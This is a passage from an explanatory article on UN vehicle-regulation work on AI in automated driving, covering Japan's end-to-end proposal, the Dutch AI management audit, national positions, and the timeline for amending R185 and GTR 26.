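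| Concept drift | A new law gives cyclists priority where they used to wait | The process for noticing such changes and retraining the model |

These questions would give authorities the common starting point that Britain and Germany asked for. Authorities could still reach different decisions, because the practices for managing each risk are only illustrative. For example, two auditors could both ask for results from Dutch streets and disagree about whether the results were good enough.

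The draft also needs structural work. In July, the group discussed its shortcomings, including how it mixes core concepts with implementation details. WP.29 has extended the group's mandate by a year so that the group can submit a formal document for the June 2027 session. Working documents are due 12 weeks before a session, so the group has to finish by about March. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists planned sessions in Tokyo in October, online on 24 and 25 November, and in Washington from 26 to 28 January.

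### Japan's three steps

Japan wants the UN to look specifically at end-to-end systems. In a paper dated 2 October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it describes them as systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. It recognises two benefits: they can respond flexibly to traffic, and they cost less to introduce in new places because they depend less on high-definition maps. Its concerns are that authorities can see little of how the model decides, that results are hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the root cause of a crash. It proposes three steps:

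1. Identify the key issues that end-to-end driving raises.
2. Discuss and organise those issues, including possible requirements that would apply only to end-to-end systems.
3. Consider specific amendments to R185 and GTR 26, based on the conclusions.

This proposal is cautious because it commits nobody to new requirements. Starting with the issues is also sensible, because not all of Japan's concerns are specific to end-to-end systems. Poor reproducibility, for example, also affects modular cars, whose perception networks can react differently to small changes in light. The two designs differ more in root cause analysis, because an end-to-end model has no log of which component failed.

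The hardest part would be defining which systems the requirements cover. Suppose R185 required extra crash records from any car driven by "a single AI model". A developer could cut its network in two and have the first half pass 1,000 unlabelled numbers to the second. The car would then have two models, so the rule wouldn't apply, but an investigator would understand no more than before. The rule might also cover Waymo's system, because developers can train such a system end to end, even though it outputs readable objects and an inspector can check some of its intermediate results.

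A better rule would depend on what the manufacturer can demonstrate. If it can't show which intermediate result led to a late braking decision, it would have to keep a recording complete enough to replay through the same software. This would address Japan's concern about crash investigations without a legal definition of "end-to-end".

### The Dutch alternative

The Netherlands made its proposal to the working group on AI on 22 October, a few days before the group met in Tokyo. The proposal would add an AI management system to those manufacturers already have for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The new system would cover data handling, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in use. It would draw on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for organisations that develop or use AI.

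Under this approach, rules would govern the company's processes without setting technical requirements for the model. The Netherlands says regulators would then not need AI test procedures for each product or have to re-approve model updates. For the retrained junction model, the authority would not need to approve the new weights, but an auditor would check that the company's procedures require it to compare lane changes before and after retraining, and that staff acted on the smaller gaps.

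The main advantage is that the audit can keep up with frequent retraining, so the company can release updates that fix dangerous faults without waiting for a new assessment. The audit can also reveal failed tests that the company left out of its report.

But a company can follow a good process and still release a bad model. Suppose an AI management certificate lasts three years, as certificates for update systems can, and the company releases a new model every month. If one of those 36 versions has a serious fault that the company missed, and the auditor examines the records of six versions, the auditor has a one-in-six chance of checking the faulty one. Even then, the records may not show the fault.

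The proposal also conflicts with the 2024 recommendation that companies should not significantly change certified functions without resuming certification. The two can be reconciled only if updates that skip re-approval stay within limits that the authority and company agreed in advance, as with the FDA's plans for medical AI. The company might then only have to record an update that reduced the smallest lane-change gap by half a metre, but would need the authority to re-approve one that reduced it by seven metres.

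Manufacturers may dislike having to certify another system. In September, OICA, CLEPA and another industry body objected to a separate plan to have one authority handle both management certificates and vehicle approvals. They said it would lead to double or triple approvals of the same management system. An AI management system could cause similar duplication, because R185 already requires a safety management system that can cover training and data. The Netherlands could reduce the burden by making its proposal an extra chapter of the safety management audit.

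### Neutral rules or AI-specific ones?

Governments and industry do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI-specific rules:

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| OICA and SAE International | In 2023, wanted WP.29 to adopt its AI guidance as a formal resolution |
| Canada | In January 2026, urged experts to work with industry and not to consider regulation mature enough |
| European Commission | In March 2026, questioned whether the AI group's revised task would still meet some governments' needs |
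| Sweden | Supports the group, but wants clarity in the longer term on how authorities should assess AI |
| Japan | Wants to consider requirements for end-to-end systems |
| Netherlands | Wants a technology-neutral audit of the company's processes |

The carmakers supported a resolution as guidance, not as a set of binding limits. When the AI group was set up, the EU had insisted that the group's work should not rule out binding requirements later. Canada's remark, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026), reflects a reasonable fear of fixing rules too early. A 2023 rule for end-to-end models would probably not have covered models that write out their reasoning or respond to a passenger's words.

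The best argument for technology-neutral rules is that a car that brakes late endangers a pedestrian equally whatever software it runs. If a learned model and a hand-written planner both pass the same demanding tests, it seems unfair to burden only one of them. Neutral rules also avoid the problem of defining AI. The AI group's April draft defined AI-based systems as "connectionist systems" trained with machine learning, roughly neural networks. That definition would cover a small pedestrian detector in a modular car as well as a model that does all the driving.

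However, neutral wording can still favour one technology. R171 is nominally technology-neutral, but some of its clauses and tests suit hand-written software better than a learned model. The draft supplement on repeatability for algorithms that are not rule-based would add a small AI-specific provision to R171.

General rules also leave more to each authority's expertise. R185 requires a safety case but doesn't specify what an inspector should ask about pretrained weights. An experienced authority will ask about them anyway, but a less experienced one may not, and other countries would still have to recognise its approval.

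The best approach is probably to set the same safety requirements for all driving systems but ask for different evidence depending on how each system was built. R185 could require every car to handle a hidden pedestrian equally well. The manufacturer of a hand-written planner could support its claim with the braking rule and tests of each component. The manufacturer of a learned model would have to supply results from scenes kept out of training, a description of its data, and a comparison with the previous version. The UN could put these expectations in its guidance first and make them binding once authorities have used them on a few real approval applications.

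### When R185 could change

The new working group that will amend R185 and GTR 26 holds its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its work items include end-to-end AI, system updates, safety cases and remote assistance. The group's draft terms of reference require decisions by consensus and proposals that are "performance based and technology neutral". Japan would therefore find it difficult to persuade the group to adopt a requirement that names end-to-end systems. A requirement based on what a manufacturer can demonstrate would have a better chance.

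| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | The AI group's reference document goes to WP.29 |
| January 2028, or sooner | GRVA receives intermediate drafts amending R185 and GTR 26 |
| August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk classification applies to AI in vehicles |
| January 2029 at the latest | GRVA receives the final drafts |

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the plan includes at least two rounds of amendments. R185 will take about a year to get from GRVA's January 2026 session to its earliest possible entry into force. At the same pace, amendments from the January 2028 drafts would take effect in early 2029, and those from the final drafts in early 2030. The present text will therefore apply to a manufacturer that applies in 2027 with an end-to-end model, and the authority will have to decide for itself what to ask about the model's training.
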